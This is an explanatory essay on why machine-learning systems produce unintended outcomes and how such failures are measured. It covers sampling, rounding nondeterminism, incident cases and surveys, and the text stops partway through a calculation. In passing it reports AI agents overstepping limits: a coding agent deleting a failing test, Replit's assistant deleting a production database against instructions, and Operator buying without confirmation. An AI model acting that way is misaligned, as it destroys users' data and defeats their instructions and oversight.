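# Unintended outcomes in the ordinary use of machine-learning systems: where they come from and how they are measured

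## How a learned system turns a request into an output

Machine learning is a way of building software in which developers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules. Spam filters, credit-scoring models, chatbots and software agents that edit code or handle refunds are all learned systems. Even when nobody has attacked or misused them and nothing in them has broken, they sometimes do things that neither the developer nor the user wanted. For example, a spam filter can send a job offer to the junk folder, or a chatbot can cite a court case that never existed. These unintended outcomes have several different causes, most of which arise at identifiable points on the path from request to output.

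### Fitting parameters to examples

The spam filter's developer collects, say, 100,000 emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and writes a formula that turns any email into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is spam. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. One might be the weight given to the word "invoice". The scores are useless at first because the parameters start with arbitrary values.

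The developer also needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the scores match the marks. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the right answer, averaged over all the examples. A probability of 0.9 on the right answer gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training program calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

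Training produces a statistical summary of the examples, not a rule. Suppose that 100 of the emails look identical to the formula, and that people marked 70 of them as spam. The score with the lowest loss for these emails is 0.7, the proportion in the data. The formula uses the same weights to score every other email. The summary is usually good on common cases and vaguer on rare ones, and the formula still returns a number for a case unlike anything in the data. A programmer can check whether a written rule is right by reading it, but can't check a list of a billion weights that way.

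### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a system that sorts things into categories. It produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the software acts. A threshold of 0.5 sends all 100 of the lookalike emails to the junk folder, including the 30 that people wanted, while a threshold of 0.9 sends all 100 to the inbox, including the 70 that are spam. No threshold avoids both errors, because the formula gives all 100 emails the same score.

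The threshold is a human decision about which mistakes to accept, and it usually sits outside the trained part of the system. A bank can therefore change who gets a loan without retraining anything. With a threshold of 0.5, applicants who score 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite answers even though their scores are nearly identical.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

A language model, the component at the centre of a chatbot, does something similar on a much larger scale. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, puts a typical vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. From the text so far, called the context, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. It does this by condensing the context into a list of numbers and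 comparing that list with a learned list for each token. A closer match gives a higher logit. Training can use the same loss as the spam filter, with the token that actually came next in the training text as the right answer.

Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest logits. A three-token vocabulary with logits of 2.0, 1.9 and 0 illustrates the effect of temperature.

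| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| B | 1.9 | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| C | 0 | 6.6% | 0.003% |

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 6.69 and 1, which add up to 15.08, and dividing each by the total gives the middle column. At 0.2 the formula first divides the logits by 0.2, giving 10, 9.5 and 0. Token C's probability falls to about one in 35,000, but token B is still chosen more than a third of the time because its logit is only 0.1 below the leading token's. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits divided by the temperature, so the temperature would have to fall to about 0.02 to push B below 1%. People often lower the temperature to make outputs consistent, which works well when one token is clearly ahead and rather badly when two are close.

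The software then picks a token. When sampling, it draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a number below 0.490 gives A, one from there to 0.934 gives B, and anything higher gives C. Many systems remove the least likely tokens before drawing. One rule for this, called top-p, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. A total of 0.9 would keep A and B and remove C.

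The cut is made because temperature alone never brings any token's probability to zero, and small chances accumulate over many draws. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each draw has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one.

Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling one. Practitioners also call it temperature zero, though software has to treat that setting as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. The method gives identical text when the logits are identical at every step, but on a real server they can shift slightly because of rounding and the other requests the machine is processing. Greedy decoding maximises only the probability of the next token, which may not maximise the probability of the whole answer.

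### How one token changes the rest

After each choice, the software appends the token to the context, and the model computes new logits from the longer text. Choosing a different token therefore changes the input to every later step. Most of these changes are harmless, but in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the ones that matter.

The researchers went through a response from GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, token by token. At each position, they substituted every alternative token that the model had given a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and generated 30 new endings from each. A second model extracted the final answer from each ending. The researchers then tracked how the distribution of likely answers changed as the text grew, and used a statistical test to flag abrupt shifts.

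The answer to one question depended on which American actress was born on June 19, 1972. Through the first part of the response, the most common ending gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. Then the text named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967, and from there practically every ending gave Mia Sara as the answer. The response came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and here that token led away from the most probable final answer.

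The frequency of these turning points depends heavily on the task. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one turning point in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of responses on a general knowledge test and 27% on school mathematics problems. They found none on a simple coin-flipping puzzle. The study used only 30 questions per task and a single old model, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The evidence that turning points exist is stronger, and some occurred where no reader would look for them, such as at an opening bracket.

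In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at more than a million token positions in reasoning that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote for competition mathematics problems. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and rises as the probability spreads across more tokens. It was below 0.01 at about half of the positions, where the model was mostly finishing a word or an expression, and above 0.672 at a fifth. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose" were typical at the high-entropy positions, where the reasoning can go in more than one direction. The three-token example above has an entropy of about 0.89 at temperature 1, which would put it in the highest fifth.

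In most of a long answer, the preceding text nearly determines the next token, and only a few points allow several plausible continuations. The effect of an odd token therefore depends on where it falls, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* goes too far in claiming that a single one derails everything after it.

The choice of a single token can lead to a wrong answer even without randomness. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three worked examples from greedy answers by a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to school mathematics problems. In one, the model placed a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The word "invited", which the model had ranked just below the comma, would have led to the right total. Three examples are only an illustration, but they show that greedy decoding, which makes an answer repeatable,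 can produce the same wrong answer every time.

### Training on ratings

A model trained only to predict the next token will continue a text plausibly, but it may not answer a question. Developers therefore train it on additional data. The *Glossary* published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this step fine-tuning. Much of this later training uses ratings. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model's parameters to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable.

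When software can check an answer, no human rater is needed. In the method that Wang and colleagues studied, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a checker scores each answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored above the group's average and lowers it for the rest. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. With either kind of rating, the score is a stand-in for what the developer wants, and the two can differ.

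Later training changes less of the model's behaviour than one might expect. After Wang and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model this way, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as before. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) similarly reports that, on mathematics problems, a tiny fraction of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement between a base model and a reasoning model. Both findings concern mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and may not carry over to manners or tact. They suggest that ratings mostly shift the probabilities at points where the model was already uncertain, so the statistical summary from the first stage of training remains.

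### From text to action

An agent is a language model inside a loop. The surrounding software assembles a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. The model generates text, and the software reads that text as an action, such as a call to a database search tool. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the text signals that the task is finished. The model only produces tokens. OpenAI's developer guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6*, states that the programmer's own application executes such tools.

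The loop increases the effect a single token can have. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute. In one run its output begins with the command to look up the order, and in another with the command to escalate the case to a human. The outputs differ by a few tokens, but the customer gets a different service and all the agent's later steps start from different facts. Hydari and Iqbal also compare a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" with one that selects those who are "active" or "pending". The queries look similar, but the resulting reports will contain different numbers.

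### Four layers

A surprising outcome can come from the model, the sampling rule, the server or the product around them. The model is the set of parameters, and it produces the logits. If it gives the wrong token a much higher logit than any other, the later stages are unlikely to correct the answer.

The sampling rule consists of the temperature and any cut-offs. Users once controlled it but no longer can with many leading models. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a programmer reported getting an error after requesting a temperature of 0.1, because the model accepted only the default of 1. OpenAI now tells developers to remove the setting whenever a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. Anthropic has rejected any non-default temperature since Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Migration guide* adds that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed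 identical outputs" on earlier models either. The rule can also change without any action by the user. In 2025, Anthropic's *Release Notes* announced that the default top-p total had changed from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models.

The server does the arithmetic, usually for many people's requests at once. Small numerical differences in its results matter mainly when two tokens are nearly tied, as A and B are in the table.

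The product is everything else: hidden instructions, retrieved documents, tools, safety filters, and the choice of which model answers. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be sensitive to instruction files in a project folder, and strongly recommends that developers audit them. When Claude Opus 5 refuses a request on cybersecurity grounds, Anthropic lets developers pass it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also turned on reasoning by default in Opus 5, so a request that ran without it on Opus 4.8 now runs with it, even if the programmer changed only the model's name. A user who types the same sentence twice does not see whether any of this has changed. Controlling one layer does not control the others, so a database record can still change between two runs after a programmer fixes the random draws.

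## What counts as an unintended outcome of ordinary use, and how common it is

An unintended outcome is a result that conflicts with what the developer specified or what the user asked for. Ordinary use means using a system for a purpose its provider offers it for, without attacks, deliberate misuse or broken components. Any estimate of how common such outcomes are depends on which borderline cases are counted under these definitions.

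### Whose intention counts

Usually the developer and the user want the same thing. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle, the answer is no use to either of them.

Sometimes an outcome is unintended for only the user or only the developer. "Developer" here covers both the company that trains a model and the business that builds a product on it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund a four-month-old jacket, and the agent issues the refund even though the shop's limit is 30 days. The customer gets what they asked for, but the outcome is unintended because it breaks the shop's rule. In another case, a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, and the agent deletes the failing test. That outcome is unintended because it breaks the programmer's instruction, even if the company that built the agent has no rule about tests.

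Not doing what a user asks counts as a failure only if the request falls within what the provider offers. An agent that refuses a late refund request may disappoint the user, but it hasn't failed, because it followed the shop's policy and the shop never offered the agent as a way around it.

Many of the people a system affects are neither developers nor users. If a bank chooses a threshold for its credit scores and the software applies it correctly, a rejected applicant may be very unhappy with a result the bank intended. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) criticises research on software risk for concentrating on the organisation that builds the software and neglecting the communities it affects. A definition of unintended outcomes that considers only developers and users has some of the same weakness. But a definition that included everyone affected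 would count every disputed lending policy as a malfunction, making it hard to distinguish bad lending rules from software that fails to apply good ones.

Requests and specifications are incomplete. Someone who asks an agent to book a cheap flight to Rome on Friday probably doesn't mention that they would hate to leave at 4 a.m. A Saturday flight is clearly a failure, but people will disagree about a 4 a.m. flight on Friday. Two careful raters can therefore count different numbers of failures in the same outputs.

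### Expected but still unwanted

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published an essay called "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". "Unanticipated" describes a consequence that somebody didn't expect. It is easily confused with "unintended", which describes one they didn't want.

The spam filter's mistakes are expected but unintended. A developer who sets its threshold at 0.5 knows in advance that it will junk the 30 lookalike emails that people wanted. They accept those mistakes to catch the 70 that are spam, but would prevent every mistake if they could.

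Similarly, a developer who announces that 2% of a chatbot's answers contain a mistake has foreseen the mistakes as a group, although nobody can say which answers will be wrong. There is a statistical argument that some false statements are unavoidable even in a well-trained model, which would make them foreseeable for every developer but still unintended. A warning under the chat window that the system can make mistakes may affect who is to blame for a false answer, but it doesn't make the answer intended.

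An outcome can also be unexpected but welcome. For example, a user who asks for boat names may be happy to get a pun they didn't expect.

### Use without attack, misuse or a fault

Writers on AI safety often divide harms into accidents, which nobody wanted, and misuse, where somebody wanted the harm. The same output can fall into either category. An invented legal precedent is an unintended outcome if a chatbot gives it to a solicitor who asked for a real one, but not if it gives it to a fraudster who asked for a fake.

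In an attack, a third party interferes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page for its user carries them out. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, exclude such attacks and study how agents behave under "natural variation and incidental faults".

Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives a fairly precise legal version of ordinary use. It defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials are all evidence of this. A company that advertises a chatbot for planning holidays would therefore find it hard to argue that planning a holiday was not an intended use.

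A general chatbot has a much broader intended purpose than a spam filter, because its provider offers it for cooking, tax questions, code and many other tasks. Tan and colleagues illustrate the effect of this breadth with a cleaning robot, which meets far more varied conditions in a public park than in a flat and so has more points at which it can fail. By the same reasoning, the ordinary use of a general chatbot includes many situations that its developer never tested.

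The Act has a separate category, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Despite the name, it doesn't require bad intentions. A teacher might mark exams with a tool sold for giving feedback on homework, because the tool is already on the school's computers. This isn't ordinary use in the strict sense, since nobody offered the tool for exams. But its errors will have much the same causes as on homework, and a sensible developer would plan for them.

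Before chatbots became common, car engineers already had to deal with hazards that involve no fault. A driver-assistance system can have a working camera, computer and brakes and still not recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO's international standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers unreasonable risk from such "functional insufficiencies". The specification may be insufficient, for instance because nobody decided what the car should do at a flooded junction, or the specification may be fine and the performance insufficient, as with the pedestrian. The standard's introduction distinguishes both from hazards due to failures, such as a snapped cable. According to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, a catalogue entry for an earlier edition, that edition covers foreseeable misuse but not faults, which fall under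 the ISO 26262 series.

The car standard applies well to learned systems, because a model that gives a false answer usually has no fault that an engineer could repair. Its parameters are the ones training produced, and the server has multiplied them correctly. The distinction is harder to apply to agents, which depend on many outside tools. A slow response from a database is a fault in the database, but if the agent then tells the user that it has updated the records, the false report is the agent's failure. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by making tools fail and measuring how much the agent's success rate drops.

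### Four cases

#### Air Canada's refund rule

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The site's chatbot wrote that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The same message linked the words "bereavement fares" to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and didn't get it.

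Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this, holding that an airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The message contradicted the airline's policy and misinformed a customer who was using the chatbot for its obvious purpose, so it was an unintended outcome of ordinary use. It's less clear whether machine learning produced it. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, which could have been a language model or a set of prewritten replies in which an employee had stated the refund rule incorrectly. There is therefore not enough evidence to call the message a hallucination, though some people cite it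 as one.

#### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells software that writes and runs programs from a user's description. Rabanser and colleagues recount that in 2025 its AI assistant deleted a production database, the live data that a working product depends on, despite instructions forbidding it. The deletion clearly conflicted with the user's request.

A database that carries out a deletion command is working properly, so the deletion doesn't mean that a component is broken. An instruction in an agent's context only shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow, so it can't guarantee that the agent won't delete something. To make deletion impossible, the surrounding software has to withhold the permission. A critic could fairly say that the product should have been set up that way, but the deletion would still be an outcome that nobody wanted.

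Rabanser and colleagues mention two similar incidents. Operator, an OpenAI agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

#### The climb on Mount Shasta

Three novice hikers who set out to climb Mount Shasta in California at the end of August 2026 had to be rescued. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) reports that they told a deputy they had relied heavily on Gemini, Google's chatbot, for their route and packing. According to the sheriff's timeline in CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*, they left base camp at 3 a.m. on Sunday and reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended time to turn back. They descended in the dark, phoned for directions, and wandered off the route into a canyon, where one of them fell and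 injured his knee. Rescuers reached them the next morning.

The sheriff's office blamed Gemini for advising the hikers to bring far less food and water than they needed. That may well be right, but the shortage is weaker evidence of bad advice than it looks, because the hikers had planned an eight-hour ascent that took 16 hours, and they then spent a night in a canyon. Even a packing list adequate for the planned climb would have left them short. Judging the advice fairly would require knowing what the men told Gemini about their experience and what its replies included about turning back.

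Tan and colleagues distinguish the ways a system can fail from the consequences of those failures. By this distinction, the packing advice was an unintended outcome if it was too sparse for the climb the hikers described. The rescue was a consequence with several causes, including the decision to keep climbing for seven hours after noon.

It is also unclear whether this case counts as ordinary use. Planning a trip is a normal use of a general chatbot, but the sheriff's office advised people never to rely solely on AI for it. If a provider's instructions contain the same advice, relying on the chatbot alone starts to look like foreseeable misuse. Most users don't read instructions, so I expect a good deal of real use to be similarly hard to classify.

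#### Three drafts of a poem

Variation between runs is not a failure in itself. A user who dislikes a chatbot's poem about their dog might ask twice more in the same words, hoping for a different poem each time. Rabanser and colleagues generally score agents higher for taking the same steps each time, but they accept that this may be undesirable in creative work and let people leave it out of the score.

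Whether variation between a system's outputs counts as a failure depends on the request. A system fails if the user asks for three different poems and gets the same one three times. A 13-line draft is also a mistake if the user asked for a sonnet, even if the poem is good. We therefore can't determine how often a system fails by measuring variation alone.

### Severity and frequency

The Replit database deletion did far more damage than a wrong date in a history essay would, but a sceptic could argue that this is the only difference. In both cases a model assigned too much probability to the wrong tokens. On this view, there is one kind of failure with varying consequences, and "ordinary failure" is not a separate subject.

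The sceptic is right about many cases, where the severity of an error comes from how the system is used. Tan and colleagues describe a slightly inaccurate program for scoring students' writing. The same errors hardly matter if a school uses the program for feedback on ungraded homework, but they matter very much if a government uses it to mark the exams that decide who goes to university.

"Ordinary" describes the conditions of use, not the severity of the damage. The Replit deletion, for example, was an ordinary-use failure with a severe result. It's also unproven that all extreme failures have the same causes as small ones. Some people worry about a system that works systematically against its developers, and nobody can estimate the chance of that by counting small errors such as wrong dates.

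Even where the cause is the same, frequency and severity need separate measures. Tan and colleagues use ISO's definition of risk, which combines the consequence of an event with its likelihood, but two systems with the same combined risk can need different responses. If one system fails once in 1,000 requests at a cost of £1 each time, and another fails once in a million requests at a cost of £1,000, both lose an average of £1,000 per million requests. The first system's owner could reasonably tolerate the failures, while the second's should probably find out what the expensive failure is and make it impossible.

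Rare failures are much harder to find. In 1,000 tests, a developer has a 63% chance of seeing a failure that occurs on average once in a thousand requests, but only a 0.1% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million. A clean record over 1,000 tests is therefore almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million failure. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each request, independently, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need around three million clean runs on requests that resemble those of real users.

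For similar reasons, Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of agents' violations separately from their frequency, and keep safety out of their overall reliability average. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would get a fairly high score.

### How rare failures add up

Suppose 1.2 billion people each make one request to a chatbot in a given week. If one request in a million goes badly wrong, that's 1,200 failures a week, or about 170 a day. Even a heavy user, though, would rarely if ever see one.

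| Failure rate per request | Failures per 1.2 billion requests | Average wait for a person who makes ten requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 million | 10 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 274 years |

People who disagree about whether chatbots are reliable can both be right. If a widely used chatbot fails in a certain way once in a million requests, a user can truthfully say it has never happened to them or anyone they know, even though a journalist can find a new victim every day. Tan and colleagues list the scale of deployment as a risk factor and contrast a system that affects a community of 42 people with one that operates worldwide. If those 42 people each made one request a week, they would wait about 460 years on average for a one-in-a-million failure.

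The table gives averages, but real failures may be clustered. Many people who ask the same model the same question may get the same wrong answer, whereas doctors mostly make different mistakes from one another. A change to a model or its hidden instructions can also affect all its users on the same day. An average of 1,200 failures a week could come from a year in which most weeks had none and one week had tens of thousands.

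### What studies and surveys have found

To measure a failure rate, evaluators have to take a representative sample of real requests, decide what counts as a failure, check every answer, and divide the number of failures by the number of answers. Checking the answers usually takes the most work.

*7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for BBC Science Focus, reports on a 2025 BBC study of leading chatbots' answers to questions about the news. More than half of the answers contained significant errors. Around a fifth introduced factual mistakes, such as a wrong date, number or person. The chatbots altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

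"Significant errors" evidently covers more than wrong facts, since the figure for factual mistakes is much lower. The rates are also per answer, not per statement. An answer with 20 statements, each 97% likely to be right, has about a 46% chance of containing at least one mistake if the mistakes are independent. So even if half of the answers are flawed, far fewer than half of the statements in them may be false. Which rate is more useful depends on whether the reader needs the whole answer or one fact from it.

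The news is also an unusually hard subject, because the facts can change after a model's training ends. The BBC has an interest in the findings too, since chatbots compete with it for readers and quote its work. I would still trust the findings as evidence that news answers from 2025 often had serious problems, but I wouldn't use them to estimate errors in recipes or spreadsheets, or in the answers of newer models.

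Much more evidence exists on what users worry about. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. Other Claude-based software then sorted their answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3%. Respondents named 2.3 concerns on average. For many of them, unreliability wasn't the main one, and concern about jobs better predicted how they felt about AI overall.

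The percentage measures how many people worry. The interviewer had asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against the respondent's vision or values, which is about the future as much as the present. When Anthropic counted everyone who discussed unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions anywhere in the interview, the figure rose to 37%. Of all respondents, 29% had seen the problem themselves and 8% expected it. Nearly half of the lawyers had seen it firsthand.

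Even the 29% can't be turned into an error rate, because it also depends on how many requests people made. If everyone noticed, remembered and reported every error, we would expect roughly 29% whether people made 35 requests a year with 1% of answers wrong, 350 with 0.1% wrong, or 3,500 with 0.01% wrong. The survey results can't be used to distinguish these cases, and the errors people miss make the rate even harder to estimate.

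As Anthropic acknowledges, the respondents were also active users who already found Claude valuable enough to keep using it. The survey therefore missed people who had given up on Claude because of problems such as fake citations. It does establish that unreliability is a familiar problem to many people who like the technology, which is a good reason to measure it properly.

Developers are in the best position to do this because they can hold records of real requests, but the records alone aren't enough. If a chatbot gives three hikers bad packing advice and they thank it, the conversation looks like a success. Someone who knows the mountain would have to read it to notice the mistake. Developers may also be unable to see what happens when a business builds their model into its own product. Tan and colleagues note that analysing harm afterwards is especially difficult for platforms without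 access to their customers' data.

Scores on standard tests are easier to get, but they don't directly measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. The usual method is to hold back some of the data, train on the rest, and count errors on the part held back. Tan and colleagues point out that this assumes real use will look like the training data, which it often doesn't. A chatbot that does well on neatly written questions may do worse with misspellings or an unfamiliar dialect. A developer therefore has to check how far a test's error rate carries over to real use.

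### Why incident databases can't give a rate

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures in public databases, mostly from news stories and submissions. A rise in the number of entries doesn't show that the failure rate is rising, because nobody knows how many uses the reports came from. If use of a system grows tenfold while its failure rate halves, the number of failures still rises fivefold.

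The entries are also a small and unrepresentative sample of the failures. Moffatt's case is public because Moffatt kept a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months, and then filed a claim. Another customer who got the same message might have paid the full fare and forgotten about it. The Mount Shasta incident reached the news because the hikers needed a rescue and told a deputy about Gemini. It would not have been reported if they had got down safely.

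Some failures go unreported because people who believe a false answer don't know they have anything to report. The most convincing errors are therefore among the least likely to be recorded, while a ridiculous one may be recorded several times. Press interest also changes, so a mistake that would have made headlines when chatbots were new may now get no coverage.

Incident reports are better suited to discovering what kinds of failure exist. Tan and colleagues drew on them alongside research papers and their own professional experience, and found risks in the reports that were missing from their other sources, including people using systems for jobs they weren't built for.

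## Why the same request gives different results

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time for two reasons. Developers of most products choose to sample tokens, so the software draws new pseudo-random numbers for every run. The logits can also shift slightly between runs because of how busy servers do arithmetic. This shift is a side effect of making servers fast, and it affects even greedy decoding.

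### Ten answers to one question

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured how often ChatGPT contradicts itself. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management articles and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each one was true or false. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the original article's finding.

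| Result over ten identical prompts | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Some correct, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| All ten wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |

In 2025 ChatGPT contradicted itself on 13.2% of the hypotheses (about 95), a third less than the year before. The share it always got wrong didn't change. Cicek and colleagues describe its consistency as poor because it gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. But on just over half of those, it was wrong all ten times, which is perfectly consistent.

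Many of the errors came from ChatGPT's tendency to answer "true". In 2025, it was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses for which the original researchers had found no support. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so at most about 24% of the hypotheses can have been unsupported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and at least 76% accurate.

Ten runs also miss some of the variation. If ChatGPT gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all ten runs will agree about 35% of the time. The results also don't show whether a contradiction came from sampling or from shifts in the logits. Sampling probably accounts for most of the contradictions, since it can change a token even when the top two tokens aren't close in probability.

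Developers can make sampling repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes an option for this in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. The developer sends a number called a seed with each request, and the software derives all its pseudo-random numbers from the seed, so the same request gets the same draws. These draws give the same tokens only if the logits also stay the same. In the earlier three-token example, a draw of 0.489 selects token A, whose range ends at 0.490. If rounding moved the end of that range to 0.488, the same draw would select token B.

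### How rounding changes a sentence

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact answer, zero.

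Language models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as exactly 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven digits. A model adds long lists of numbers at every layer, so there are many places where the order of addition can change the rounded result.

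It's less obvious why the order would change between two identical requests. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the many cores of a graphics processor, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by running the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor, and the results were identical to the last bit. Some operations do depend on which core finishes first, but language models don't normally use them to generate text.

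Thinking Machines Lab instead traced the changes to the batch, the group of requests that a server computes together. The small programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch. With 200 requests, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With two requests, this would leave most of the cores idle, so the kernel splits each request's numbers among several cores and then adds the partial totals, which means the same numbers are added in a different order.

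The same batch always gives the same results, so the server as a whole is deterministic. An individual user still gets different results for the same request because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, though none of their text enters the answer.

The effect on the logits is small. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions 50 times alongside other requests and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. The probability varied by less than 0.01% for about 90% of these tokens, and by as much as 5% for only about 1%.

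The larger changes happened to tokens whose probabilities were between about 10% and 90%. The logits moved by similar amounts across tokens, but softmax turns the same movement into different changes in probability. With two tokens, raising one token's logit by 0.1 raises its probability from 50% to 52.5%, but from 99% only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found much the same pattern in models from four companies and on processors from two manufacturers. They concluded that rounding affects some models' text more than others' mainly because those models have more near-ties between candidate tokens or write longer answers.

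Under greedy decoding, a shift in the logits changes the output only if it changes which token has the highest logit, which is called a token flip. If rounding can move any logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the leading token's logit can fall by $\varepsilon$ while the runner-up's rises by $\varepsilon$, so a flip is possible only when the gap between them is no more than about $2\varepsilon$. Yuan and colleagues show a flip in a reasoning model. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. On a different server set-up, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%.

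Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, as Queens is part of New York City, but the model then continued from a different text, and the wording varied more and more.

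When the engineers switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size caused the variation in their test, though they used only one prompt and one model.

### How often tokens flip

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) counted flips in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. They gave it fixed passages of text and recorded its top-ranked token at each of 32,640 positions. They ran each passage twice alone and then in a batch of 32.

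The batch changed the top token at 62 positions, or 0.19%, while the second solo run changed none. This supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation, because if the cores' finishing times had caused the changes, the two solo runs should also have differed. All 62 changes happened where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of the positions had a gap that small, and the top token stayed the same at most of them.

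If each of 500 steps in a longer answer had an independent 0.19% chance of a flip, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.9981^{500} \approx 61\%$$

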